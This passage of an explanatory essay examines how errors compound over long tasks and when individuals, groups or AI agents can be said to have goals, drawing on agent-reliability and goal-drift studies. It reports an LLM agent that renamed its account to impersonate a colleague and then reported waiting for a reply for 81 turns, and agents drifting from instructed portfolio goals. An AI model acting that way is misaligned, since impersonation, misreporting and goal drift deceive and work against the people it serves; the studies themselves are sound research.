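H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and about 693 at 99.9 per cent, so a small improvement in single steps can make much longer tasks possible.

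They then tested models on a task that needs no planning. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first sum right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

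To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made afterwards. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after many mistakes is another mistake.

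Self-conditioning can do harm only after a first mistake. It then makes recovery harder, as if each stray step made the walker on the beach more likely to stray again. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. In another test, the researchers gave models many words in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80 per cent accuracy, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. However, the task is artificial, and its main score gives no credit for correcting a mistake.

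The later *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analyses 23,392 runs by ten models on more realistic tasks. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would be expected to complete 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2 per cent. The paper attributes such shortfalls to clustered errors, because a model that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick to it.

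Clustered failures alone can't explain the shortfall, because clustering raises the chance that every step succeeds. Two steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time will both succeed 81 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 90 per cent of the time if they always fail together. For a model to do worse than the formula predicts, later steps must be harder or recovery must become rarer. The models' average success fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones, then stayed near that level, at 52.1 per cent, on the longest.

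Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend on how it chooses its actions. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents in environments without randomness. Agents that scored one step at a time made short-sighted mistakes early and rarely recovered, while those that looked ahead and compared whole courses of action recovered consistently, wherever they made their first mistake.

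Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems for missed chances to recover. Their opening example comes from a different set of runs. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

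In the 95 runs, the fault typically arose less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 per cent of them, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it, so most of these failures can't be blamed on missing information. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, yet no response removed the faulty plan or belief. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample includes only failures, so it doesn't measure how often successful agents repair their mistakes.

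A failed task may also be nearly finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 models on 77 computer tasks and found that many runs kept improving for a long time but never passed.

### Correcting towards a stand-in

Correction brings a system closer to whatever it measures, which may not be the goal. Suppose somebody has moved the line on the beach 3 units to the left. The walker will follow the moved line faithfully, and her average squared distance from the original one will be

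3² + 1.33 = 10.33

Better correction can reduce the 1.33 but not the 9.

The writer's word count can mislead her in the same way. Suppose she works 20 hours a week and can either draft or revise 200 words an hour. If she divides her time equally, she finishes 2,000 words a week. If her publisher pays for drafted words, she may spend all 20 hours drafting. Her count then rises by 4,000 words a week, but none of them are finished. Drafted words were a good measure of progress only as long as she also revised them, and the payment gave her a reason to stop revising. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, warning that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control.

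A wrong stand-in produces consistent errors, while uncorrected random errors scatter the results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no goal consistently. If a model attempts the same task many times, its average error splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The *bias* is the gap between the model's average result and the right one, and the *variance* measures how much its results differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. A share near 0 means the model keeps making the same mistake, and a share near 1 means its mistakes are inconsistent.

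Researchers gave four models or families of models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance rather than bias. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance without affecting the bias. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

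Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The blogger RobertM replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, though it would hardly ever be wrong, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. The research team accepted in reply that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated attempts and that they had overstated some of the implications. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, still defended simple measurable definitions, because he expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments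 do.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so the scatter may come from the questions rather than the models.

The example of the walker suggests another reason for caution. If she heads for the moved line without correcting her course, after 100 steps her squared bias is 9 and her variance is 100, so her error-incoherence is 92 per cent. If she corrects half her distance from that line at each step, her error-incoherence is 13 per cent, although she is heading for the same wrong line. Inconsistent failures in today's models are therefore weak evidence about how the same models would fail if they became better at correcting themselves. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers specify the training objective badly, the resulting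 bias will come to dominate as models improve.

### Results that nobody intended

People can also pursue their own goals without making a mistake and together produce an outcome that none of them intended. In a theatre, one spectator stands up to see better, and those behind her have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing, and nobody can see any better than before. Each spectator was right that standing would improve the view, given what the others were doing. More skilful spectators would end up in the same position. Somebody would have to respond to the audience as a whole, as an usher might, to correct the result.

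The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave the classic statement of the idea in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). He wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are the result of human action but not "the execution of any human design". The economist Friedrich Hayek adapted Ferguson's phrase for the title of his 1967 essay, *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design*. He argued that dividing everything into the natural and the artificial leaves no place for things like language, money and markets, which people made without planning them.

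Hayek's own example, from an earlier work, is a footpath through wild country. The first people to cross each look for the easiest way. Each one leaves the ground a little clearer, so the next person is more likely to go the same way. Eventually a path forms, though each person only wanted to get across. The walkers coordinate much as ants do when they follow scent marks.

The sociologist Robert Merton asked why people fail to foresee such results. His 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* names five sources:

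- ignorance
- error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again
- what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone wants a near result so badly that she doesn't consider what comes after it
- basic values that require an action whatever its consequences
- public predictions that change what people do, and so prevent what they predicted

Merton's example of the fourth, which he took from Max Weber, is a religious ethic of hard work and thrift. It makes believers rich, and their wealth then weakens the ethic. For the fifth, he suggested that Marx's forecast of ever more concentrated wealth encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the concentration.

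A longer span would help with only some of these. Someone who could predict further ahead would be less ignorant, but foresight doesn't help a person who refuses on principle to consider the consequences. Publishing a forecast can even make the problem worse.

### Goals that change on the way

In his *Ethics* (1886), the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt described another way in which outcomes depart from intentions, which he called the *heterogony of ends*, meaning that ends arise out of other ends. An action has effects that its original motive didn't include, and some of these effects become motives for the next action. Suppose the writer begins a history of mining because she needs a promotion. In an archive, she finds the letters of a miner's widow, grows fond of her, and ends up writing the widow's life. Her actions fit her aims at each stage, yet the finished book is far from the one she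 planned. Unlike the walker, she wouldn't correct the difference, even if somebody gave her back her original outline.

An agent can also come to treat a means as an end. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs of this in four models that managed a simulated share portfolio. The agents had instructions to minimise the emissions of the companies they invested in, but first to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always went back to minimising emissions, even after 64 simulated quarters of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after only 16. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

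Arike and colleagues also tested possible causes of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit-seeking period with one long message that repeated a single token (a fragment of text), so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's replies with random strings, the drift grew with the number of replies replaced. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their past behaviour. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations could have been due to chance.

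Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models and an instruction to maximise profits. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, kept for comparison, none of the models drifted noticeably in 30 steps, even under pressure from messages that argued for lower emissions. The researchers then made each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The instruction was unchanged, but Qwen3-235B and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder test, where a model took over after a long spell of pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the original one. Several others put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and each experiment used only ten runs per model, so the results may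 not hold for 2026 models.

The term *goal drift* covers two different things here. When Arike and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini what its goal was in the hardest setting, it usually named the wrong one, which at least resembles a changed goal. Many of the newer models identified the right goal but still failed to act on it, which looks more like poor execution. In the takeover experiment, the researchers kept the instruction the same but changed the record of past actions, and the outcome changed. So the instruction alone doesn't determine what the agent will pursue.

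Slow drift is hard to stop because each action along the way can look reasonable, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. A final check may reveal the problem only after the agent has done most of the work. The paper therefore trains a second model to watch an agent as it works and intervene when it drifts.

### When a result is evidence of a goal

If results differ from intentions in so many ways, a result alone can't show what a system was aiming at. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, distinguishes goals from functions. A *goal* is an objective that a mind represents and uses to regulate behaviour, like the target in a feedback loop. A *function* is an effect that helps sustain the behaviour that produces it, even if nobody represents that effect. Walking along Hayek's path keeps it clear, which attracts more walkers, so keeping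 the path clear is a function of walking on it. Similarly, a taste for sugar has the function of helping people survive and reproduce.

Castelfranchi also describes automatic actions that come with an expectation. A driver who brakes out of habit expects the car to slow down, and the habit gets stronger when it does, but she didn't start from an objective and work out how to reach it. He argues that people therefore expect many results they don't intend. A fair-minded person may expect to feel guilty if she cheats, and this expectation may help keep her honest, but her aim is to be fair.

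Goals and functions lead to different behaviour when something goes wrong. If a tree falls across the path, the walkers go round it and in time the path moves, but a ranger whose job is to keep the path open will clear the tree.

This difference helps with a dispute over British management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Wikipedia's *The purpose of a system is what it does* quotes him as saying that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it "constantly fails to do". People generally use the maxim against the idea that the intentions of those who design or run a system reveal its purpose. Anil Dash, in *Systems* (2024), goes further and recommends starting by assuming that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce.

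In April 2025, Scott Alexander criticized the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He argued that, taken literally, it implies that a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients and that the Ukrainian army's purpose is to be stuck in a long stalemate. The blog post *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025) quotes a passage in which he adds that nobody uses the maxim for obvious cases, such as airlines that carry passengers. He says people use it to argue, for instance, that police who solve few crimes must be there to tolerate crime.

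One reply, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, defends the maxim as a useful rule of thumb. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander describes the most popular defence, which is that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at another purpose that matters more to the people involved. He agrees that this is worth considering, but objects that the maxim presents it as the only possible explanation.

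The maxim is a good warning against trusting mission statements, but it doesn't distinguish an aim from a limitation or a side effect. A better test is whether the system would restore the result if something disturbed it. This follows from persistence and plasticity, because a system that aims at a result should work against anything that takes it away. Suppose a new drug lets the hospital cure 80 per cent of its patients instead of two-thirds. The hospital will keep using the drug, and nobody will try to bring the rate back down. So two-thirds was the most the hospital could do, and its aim was to cure people.

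The same question can reveal a hidden aim. Suppose a new detective unit doubles the number of crimes the police solve. If the chiefs keep the unit, they weren't trying to protect criminals, though they may have been too indifferent to set it up earlier. If they cut its budget, and then obstruct it in some other way when the city restores the money, they probably want those crimes to stay unsolved.

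A system can return to an earlier state without having a goal. A marble rolls back to the bottom of its bowl, and traffic jams often come back after a city widens a busy road, because more people drive. A system may also have a goal and fail to restore anything, like the agent that waited 81 turns for a reply. Its inaction shows little about its goal, because it never noticed that anything had gone wrong.

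## When a composite can be said to have a goal

If a fire destroyed two chapters of the writer's book, she would check her outline to see what they covered and write them again, and her editor would extend the deadline. This recovery would be good evidence that something has the goal of finishing the book, but it wouldn't show whose goal it is. The goal may be the writer's alone, and she uses the outline and the editor's help to reach it. Or it may belong to all three together, in which case it could differ from what the writer or the editor wants.

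### What would have to carry the goal

In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen coined three terms for what a mind with a goal would need. The *telopheme* is the element that specifies the mind's ultimate effects. The *telophore* is the smallest set of elements that makes the telopheme effective. The *telotect* is whatever process produces both. In a thermostat, the telopheme would be the setting of 20 degrees. The telophore would include the sensor, the switch and the wire to the boiler, because without them the setting would not affect the temperature. The telotect would be the people and machines that designed and built the thermostat.

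A telophore can be much smaller than the whole mind. To know that an agent will act effectively on its goal, we need to know that its beliefs about the results of its actions will be accurate, but not what all those beliefs are. Similarly, to know whether the writer will finish, we need to know that she notices when a chapter fails and can repair it, but not everything she has learned about mining.

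Benson-Tilsen also describes three ways an element may determine a mind's effects. It may do so *densely*, if it is compact compared with the behaviour it directs; *knowably*, if the mind's structure makes it clear that those effects will follow; or *wieldily*, if someone with access could redirect the mind to any outcome by rewriting the element. A utility function in an idealised, all-powerful agent would meet all three conditions, as long as we could translate what we want into the agent's terms. If the agent encrypted its utility function, outsiders could no longer read or rewrite it, though it might still direct the agent as before.

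The writer's outline passes the first test, since one page helps to direct three years of work. It does badly on the third. If someone replaced the chapter list with one for a book about shipbuilding, she would notice and put the old list back, so something besides the outline maintains her purpose.

Benson-Tilsen makes a related point about a powerful mind that a human can correct. If the human can change anything in the mind and it still has the same goal a year later, that is partly because the human left the goal alone. Nothing inside the mind can fully explain why the goal persisted, so the telophore, the structure that carries the goal, includes both the mind and the human. By the same reasoning, if the editor can veto or redirect any chapter, she is part of the structure that carries the book's purpose. She doesn't necessarily share that purpose, since she may have left the book alone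 because she was too busy to read it.

A telotect can do its work and then disappear. For example, an agent's decision theory might lead it to rewrite itself to follow a better one. The first theory helped build the final structure, but it can't have been part of the telophore, because the agent still pursues its goal without it. So one way to find the telophore is to look for what stays the same while the rest of the mind changes.

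Benson-Tilsen thinks that humans don't have a telopheme, at least not yet. People have preferences about how to settle conflicts between their preferences. Such a preference belongs to the telopheme because it is part of what a person wants, and also to the telophore because it helps turn her other wants into action. If settling these conflicts takes the whole mind, he adds, the idea of a telopheme is "just confused". He later marked doubts about the whole scheme in the text, and in a comment on the essay he accepts that the concepts don't really work as he set them out, because people can value a process or a quality of mind for its own sake.

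These doubts are a good reason not to expect every mind to store its goal in a separate part. The terms are still useful for composites whose parts we can tell apart, because rewriting a goal, breaking the machinery that makes it effective, and changing the process that built both are different experiments.

### Systems that would adapt

Another approach is to look for agents without first looking for a carrier. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that exactly fits a pipe stops the water as well as a valve does, but it doesn't meet this definition because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

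Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right, but one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, and give it enough trials to learn this. The chances for left and right swap, so a mouse that wants cheese will start trying to go left. That change is the evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese.

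A further experiment can test whether the mouse ends up on the right only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenters hand out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If it still adapts to end up on the right, it wants to be there for some other reason.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most trained programs the same way, because a program can't adapt to new effects of its actions once training stops, though the training process could have. They conclude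 that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The thermostat's goal can still be causally real. Reversing the heater tests whether the device can find another way to reach the goal when the old one stops working, which is a separate question.

The number of agents in a system can depend on how much detail we model. Some learning programs have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, Kenton and colleagues find two agents. The actor's goal is to do well by the critic's estimates, and the critic's goal is to make those estimates match the actual reward. In a coarser model that leaves out the estimates, they find one agent, whose goal is to influence the reward itself. They consider both models accurate, so the composite has a goal that neither part has by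 itself.

The method can also merge separate agents. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot that share a goal, it assigned all their decisions to a single agent, which the researchers regard as a mistake. A shared goal is therefore not enough to make two agents into one.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. A system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing that it pursues the goal. Here is how they score a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right:

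1. They name the supposed goal, which is getting the cheese.
2. For every possible rate of success, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. For 80 per cent, this is a mouse that goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8, whichever side it is on. This step avoids the assumption that only a perfect mouse can have a goal.
3. They choose the rate that best predicts the real mouse, and calculate how much better it does than a coin toss.

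The score is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse did. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always turns right is just as predictable, but it scores 0 because it finds the cheese only half the time, and assuming it wants cheese doesn't help us predict its moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because we can predict its moves perfectly from where the cheese is, though nobody would say it was trying to get the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases.

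This measure considers only goals about chosen features of the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, so it avoids the trivial goals that the telos measure had to discount. But the score then depends heavily on which features we choose. If we allow goals about the mouse's own movements, any mouse with fixed habits gets the top score.

An experiment on a 40-square grid shows how the measure can favour the wrong description. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best way for an agent to reach a goal area when wind sometimes blew it off course. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for the goal they had given the agent fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More ways of acting now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. They also had a neural network search for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves. The goal it found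 scored between 32 and 36 throughout, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal of reaching the nearest squares therefore predicted the agent's moves better than the goal the researchers had given it.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about distant goals. Suppose the writer's actions today can affect the finished book only through the state of things tomorrow morning, including her manuscript, her memory and what she has told her editor. Then her score for aiming at some state of affairs tomorrow morning is at least as high as her score for aiming at the book. The proof assigns each possible state tomorrow morning a value equal to the expected quality of the book that follows, much as the learning program assigned a value to state B for the goal beyond it.

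An observer therefore doesn't have to wait three years for evidence that the writer is aiming at something. But the theorem doesn't work in reverse. Someone who cared only about tomorrow's word count might behave today just as she does, so an observer can see the direction of her work in a day and still not know its purpose.

### Can anyone measure this objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its objections is that the same behavior can fit many descriptions of a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese in a simple grid might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Each description can be made more specific by adding a condition, and the mouse may behave the same way under all of them.

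Experiments can answer many of these questions. We can swap the cheddar for brie, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still runs. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but this is also true of claims about causes. Doctors can establish that a drug cures patients without testing it on every day of the week. We need to name the rival descriptions that matter and choose an experiment that distinguishes between them.

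Another objection concerns goals that a system can't reach. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese may look the same as one wandering at random. Both score 0 on the measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard rightly point out that this shows only that all behaviour gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none. The explorers who looked for El Dorado would also score 0 for reaching it, because nothing they did could get them there. An experimenter can test the mouse by putting the cheese back. The nearest equivalent for the explorers would be to give them a different map and see whether they changed course.

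Separating aims from abilities also helps. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an agent's performance on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is the performance it would reach by making full use of its abilities. If random moves would earn 20 points on a task, full use of its abilities would earn 60, and the agent earns 50, its score is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. A weak agent can therefore score 1 on a task it mostly fails, as long as it does its best.

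The hardest objection for composites involves two mice that can both smell the cheese, see what the other decides, and move at the same time. Each mouse's choice then depends on the other's, so the causal model contains a loop and the standard calculation no longer works. If the mice are competing, one that sees its rival walk away from the cheese must work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists can look for strategies that are best replies to each other, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

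Part of this problem is timing. A mouse can't react to a move before it happens, so if we divide time into small enough steps, each mouse reacts to the other's previous move and that loop disappears. We can also hold one mouse's habits fixed and score the other as if its rival were part of the maze. This gives each mouse a usable score, but we can't tell from it how either would behave with a different rival.

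We also can't tell from the score whether the pair has a goal of its own. Suppose each mouse has its own choice and its own cheese, and both always find their cheese. As a pair, they score 1.39 for the goal of getting as much cheese as possible, which is twice each mouse's own score of 0.69. They would get the same score if neither knew the other existed. To show that the pair was pursuing a common goal, we would have to see one mouse make up for the other's failures, for example by fetching both pieces when the other was lame.

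Looking for a goal inside the system raises other difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They also point out that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which found cells in mouse brains that track progress through a task rather than the goal itself. A writer could similarly be guided by how far she has got.

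In the classifier experiment, one way of reading goals failed on one kind of network, which is weak evidence that no method could succeed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reads a model's activity while it works, rather than its weights. The researchers had a language model navigate a fully visible grid. They altered the grid in ways that left the task equally hard, to check that the model's behaviour didn't depend on irrelevant details. They also trained probes to detect how the model represented the grid and which moves it planned, so they could ask whether a wrong turn made sense given that representation.

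Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They allow that the scores may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their conclusion seems right, but that doesn't make the scores arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and two people who agree on the frame will get the same answer. Kenton and colleagues likewise describe a choice of variables as a frame. The objection also has less force against claims about causes. How we describe the mouse may affect whether it wants cheese or hunger relief, but it doesn't change whether the mouse turned round when we moved the cheese.

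*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, proposes using interventions like these to distinguish systems that merely seem to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Storing and stabilising are worth testing separately. The two-wheeled robot's "lamp" setting stores its goal, but nothing in the robot protects the setting from being changed. The writer both stores and stabilises her goal, since she would restore her outline after the prank.

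### Groups that disagree with their members

When the parts of a composite are people, each has her own goals and opinions. Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that a group's view can't always be what most of its members think.

Suppose a publisher's board of three will publish the writer's book only if it is good and will also sell. The members' opinions are:

| | It is good | It will sell | Publish it |
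|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Bea | yes | no | no |
| Carl | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every member is consistent, but the majority view is not. The board thinks that the book is good and will sell, yet refuses to publish it. This is the *discursive dilemma*. It can easily arise over time. If the board votes on quality in January, on sales in March and on publication in June, the June vote can contradict the earlier ones without anyone changing her mind.

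List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views. Changing the rule therefore can't remove the problem without giving up at least one of these requirements.

The board could stop treating all questions alike and vote only on quality and sales, then let those votes decide about publication. It would then publish the book, although two of its three members are against it. On another board, Ann is still in favour, but Bea and Carl think that the book is bad and won't sell. The members are again two to one against publishing, but this board rejects the book. So we can't work out a board's decision on publication from its members' opinions on publication alone. We also need their opinions on quality and sales, and the rule that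 combines them.

List and Pettit infer that a group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes, even though they depend only on the members and how they are organised. This establishes that a group can hold a judgement most of its members reject. To have a goal, the board would also have to act on the judgement and persist. Suppose the printer goes bankrupt and the board hires another, because its rules commit it to publishing books it has judged good and saleable. Most members would still rather drop the book. If the board switched to a direct vote on publication, it would drop the book even if no member had changed her mind. The rule therefore affects the outcome in a way that no member's wish explains, which is strong evidence that the goal belongs to the board.

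### When members gain by combining

A composite may break up if its members would do better alone. In 2025, Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo studied when pooling can leave every member better off. They represent each member by a probability distribution over outcomes. A member's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A member gains from pooling if its average score is higher when outcomes follow the pooled distribution than when they follow its own.

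Whether pooling can benefit every member depends on the method. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities and can never make every member strictly better off. A member scores outcomes drawn from another member's distribution no higher, on average, than that other member does. So the member with the highest average score under her own distribution can't gain by mixing in the others. *Logarithmic pooling* raises each member's probabilities to a power that reflects her weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This can make every member better off, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, a member gains only if the pool gives the outcome she favours a higher probability than she does, and it can't do that for every member.

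Suppose two co-authors each think their book has a 90 per cent chance of becoming a biography. The first gives a history 9 per cent and a novel 1 per cent, and the second reverses those two figures. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling multiplies the two authors' probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root, which gives 0.9 for the biography and 0.03 for each of the others. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 93.75 per cent for the biography and 3.125 per cent for each of the others. Each author's average score rises from −0.358 to −0.318. Linear pooling would lower it to −0.445.

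Both authors gain because pooling makes the outcomes they disagree about less likely, but this works only if they largely agree. If each gave the biography only 50 per cent and split the rest 45 to 5 in opposite directions, logarithmic pooling would lower both their scores from −0.86 to −1.14.

The scoring rule treats the probability of an outcome as a measure of how much a member wants it. This makes sense if the distribution describes what she is steering towards. If it describes what she expects, then under the theorem a member who fears a disaster and thinks it very likely would, oddly, count as better off when it became more likely. Even when everyone gains, the result shows only that the members have a reason to combine, not that the combination will correct its course when something goes wrong.

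### Agents made of agents

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that we lack a good theory of *hierarchical agency*, meaning agents that consist of other agents. Game theory describes how agents on the same level cooperate or threaten one another. It is much less useful for describing how a whole relates to its own parts, as when a company exploits its staff or a department uses the company for its own ends. Kulveit would like a mathematical theory that treats both levels as agents at the same time.

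Ngo similarly hopes for a *scale-free* theory, whose principles would apply equally to a person's drives, the person and an institution. He thinks of an agent at each scale as a coalition. Members of a coalition may gain by exaggerating what they want. Suppose a publisher chooses covers by adding up how strongly each person wants each design. The editor wants the blue cover with a strength of 3, and the designer wants the red one with a strength of 2. If the designer reports 4 instead, he gets the red cover. To serve its members, a coalition therefore needs a rule that gives them no reason to exaggerate. Both proposals are research programmes, and neither yet provides a general test for when a composite is an agent.

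Composites can also create parts that have goals of their own. Suppose the writer asks an assistant to find a photograph of the miner's widow, then cuts the chapter it was for. The assistant's goal is *managed* if he then stops looking, and *unmanaged* if he goes on searching, perhaps spending the money set aside for maps. Most parts fall between the two. The writer can supervise the assistant closely, or she can choose someone who cares about the book and will stop without being told. If she supervises him so closely that he may do only what she has approved, he won't find the letters she didn't know existed.

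Managed goals help explain why a part may look like an independent agent while it works. The writer's assistant will try several archives and make up for setbacks, so his search has persistence and plasticity. We can tell whose purpose the search was serving only when the writer cancels the larger goal.

People disagree about whether a single mind contains several agents in this sense. On one view, a person has one planning process, which takes up different goals in turn. Her drives compete to direct it through simple associations, but make no plans themselves. On another view, the drives are more like voters, and a good deal of coherent background activity serves each one. Both views fit someone who stays up late because she dreads tomorrow, although she also wants tomorrow to go well. To tell the views apart, researchers would have to find out whether a drive can work through several steps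 towards its goal while the person is busy planning something else.

### A procedure for attributing a goal

These tests combine into a short procedure for checking whether a composite has a goal. The example here is the writer, her outline and her editor.

1. **Name the outcome and its rivals.** "They are producing a life of the miner's widow" competes with "they are producing any book that will fulfil the contract" and "they are trying to get the writer promoted". For three years, all of these may predict nearly the same work.

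2. **Disturb the outcome in a way that separates the rivals.** Suppose the publisher offers to accept a short guide to mining towns instead. If they take the offer, they were probably aiming to fulfil the contract. If they refuse and look for another publisher, the book about the widow is a better candidate. The disturbance has to be one that they can notice and repair, and it should last longer than any activity already under way. Otherwise, their response may reveal only a lack of ability, or the momentum of one part.

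3. **Replace the parts, one at a time.** If a new editor arrives and the book continues as before, the old editor didn't carry its purpose alone. If progress continues but its direction is lost, the missing part supplied the direction, as the newly arrived ants did for those carrying the food. A purpose may also be stored in several places, so that the composite can survive the loss of any one of them. In that case, we have to replace two or more parts together. We also need to check what the newcomer has read, because a new editor who has studied the old one's notes is only a partial replacement.

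4. **Change the supposed carrier and leave the rest alone.** If someone alters the outline and the book changes to match, the outline carries at least part of the goal. If someone puts the outline back, the carrier includes whoever did so, and we should repeat the test with her included. For a group, this step should also cover the rules by which its members combine their views.

5. **See which changes the outcome follows.** If it follows the writer's wishes and nobody else's, the purpose is hers, and the outline and the editor are her tools. If it follows the rule by which she and the editor settle disagreements, even when neither of them has changed her mind, the composite has a goal of its own. If the outcome keeps returning but no change to the parts or their arrangement redirects it, the goal may be only predictively real, as it would be for a marble in a bowl.

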